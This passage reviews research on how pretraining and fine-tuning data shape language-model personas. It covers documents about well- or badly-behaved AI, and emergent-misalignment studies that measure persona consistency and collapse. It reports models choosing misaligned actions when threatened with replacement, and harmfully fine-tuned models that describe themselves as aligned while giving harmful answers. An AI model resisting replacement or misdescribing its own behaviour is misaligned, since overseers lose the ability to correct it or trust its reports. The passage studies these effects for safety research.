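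Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that survived post-training and extended to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI also helped. That result bears most directly on human writing, since the removed pages came from the web. But the filter was crude and dropped 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many technical pages that only mentioned machine learning, so its effects on the model may not have been limited to reducing negative associations with AI.

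The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse on the matched scenarios, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on bad behaviour early may make it easier to target in post-training, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts.

The result was very different when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training. The model then chose the misaligned action 74% of the time, and still did so 48% of the time after post-training. Adding a platform's posts at the end of training might therefore have a more lasting effect than mixing them in from the start. But each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

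The change was also narrow. On the personality test TRAIT, the models' Big Five scores hardly differed, and post-training removed most of the differences in the dark traits. Rather than a new temperament, the models had learned what an AI does when someone threatens to replace it. Documents about well-behaved AI also didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained it on harmful examples.

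### How both results can hold

Vetter and colleagues' pages failed to give an assistant a hostile persona, while Tice and colleagues' documents changed how an assistant chose to act. The most likely reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents were explicitly about AI behaviour. A model learns how villains talk from a page about Lord Varn, but it learns how chatbots behave from an article about a chatbot that deceives its owners, and the test questions were about what an AI would do. The article did not need to be written in the assistant's voice, because it was already about assistants.

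The experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens while the model was still being built, whereas Vetter and colleagues trained a finished assistant on 1,000 pages. Choosing between two options is also easier than keeping up a persona in open-ended answers, so a weak tendency could show up in the choices but not in the answers. Models wrote both the documents that Tice and colleagues added and the answers that worked for Vetter and colleagues, so neither experiment shows that adding human-written hostile text changes an assistant's persona.

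Tice and colleagues also tried old novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. These had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes dilemmas, so mentioning AI isn't enough by itself. The reason may be that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery. The dilemma documents also resembled the test most closely.

What people on a platform say about AI could therefore shape an assistant's persona more than how they present themselves. A Reddit thread about a lying chatbot and a LinkedIn post about a tireless AI colleague both describe the role the model will later play. Researchers could compare such posts with posts by the same people on other subjects, but nobody seems to have tried.

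### A new persona or a loss of distinct ones?

All of this assumes that a misaligned model has taken on a different character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that this character isn't always coherent. The study trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time, yet for 65% to 97% of the test questions, they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries.

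The copy trained on insecure code also tended not to identify its harmful answers as its own. When it was shown one of these answers beside an alternative, it picked its own as the more likely response only 14% of the time. A researcher who relied on the models' self-descriptions would have judged half of them harmless.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful training can also weaken a model's ability to tell personas apart and keep each one consistent. They had four large models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered every question ten times.

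Before any extra training, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were at either end of the scale. Training on insecure code raised this to 73%, and training on *secure* code raised it to 48%, so a good part of the change came from further training on any kind of code. Characters also contradicted themselves more from one attempt to the next, with the measure of consistency falling by 75% on average after insecure code and 60% after secure code. On a Big Five questionnaire, GPT-4o's extreme answers doubled to 60% after insecure code but barely changed after secure code, which is cleaner evidence that harmful content matters.

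The models hadn't simply become less capable. None showed a clear loss on a general knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly on a simple task with the same answer format.

Costa and Vicente also examined how one of the models, Qwen3-235B, represented 1,000 characters internally. They measured how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied:

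PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, PR is 10, and if nearly all of it lies along one, PR is close to 1. Moving every character the same distance towards villainy would leave PR unchanged, so a fall suggests something other than a uniform shift. In the model's last layer, PR fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, and about 7 percentage points of that drop went beyond the effect of secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only half a point. The researchers trained only one model on each kind of code.

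Training on insecure code moved the characters' average answers further apart, by 70% on Costa and Vicente's measure. The word "collapse" is an awkward fit for this result, because blurred characters might be expected to converge. Costa and Vicente attribute the result to the all-or-nothing answers, which can separate characters while making each of them cruder.

The toxic persona feature could fit either account, and a model may take on a darker character and lose some of its range at the same time. When given no character to play, most models trained on insecure code rated nearly all moral concerns as important. Models without this training that were told to play a toxic character rated care and fairness as unimportant. So the retrained models didn't answer like the villains that steering brings out.

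The same ambiguity affects the personality scores of models trained on social media. The Llama copy trained on popular posts from X gave psychopathic answers three-quarters of the time. It may have picked up a nastier persona, or it may have become worse at keeping any persona steady. Xing and colleagues could check by asking both this copy and the one trained on long posts to play a patient nurse and a ruthless landlord, several times each. If only the first copy's default persona had changed, it should still play both parts well.
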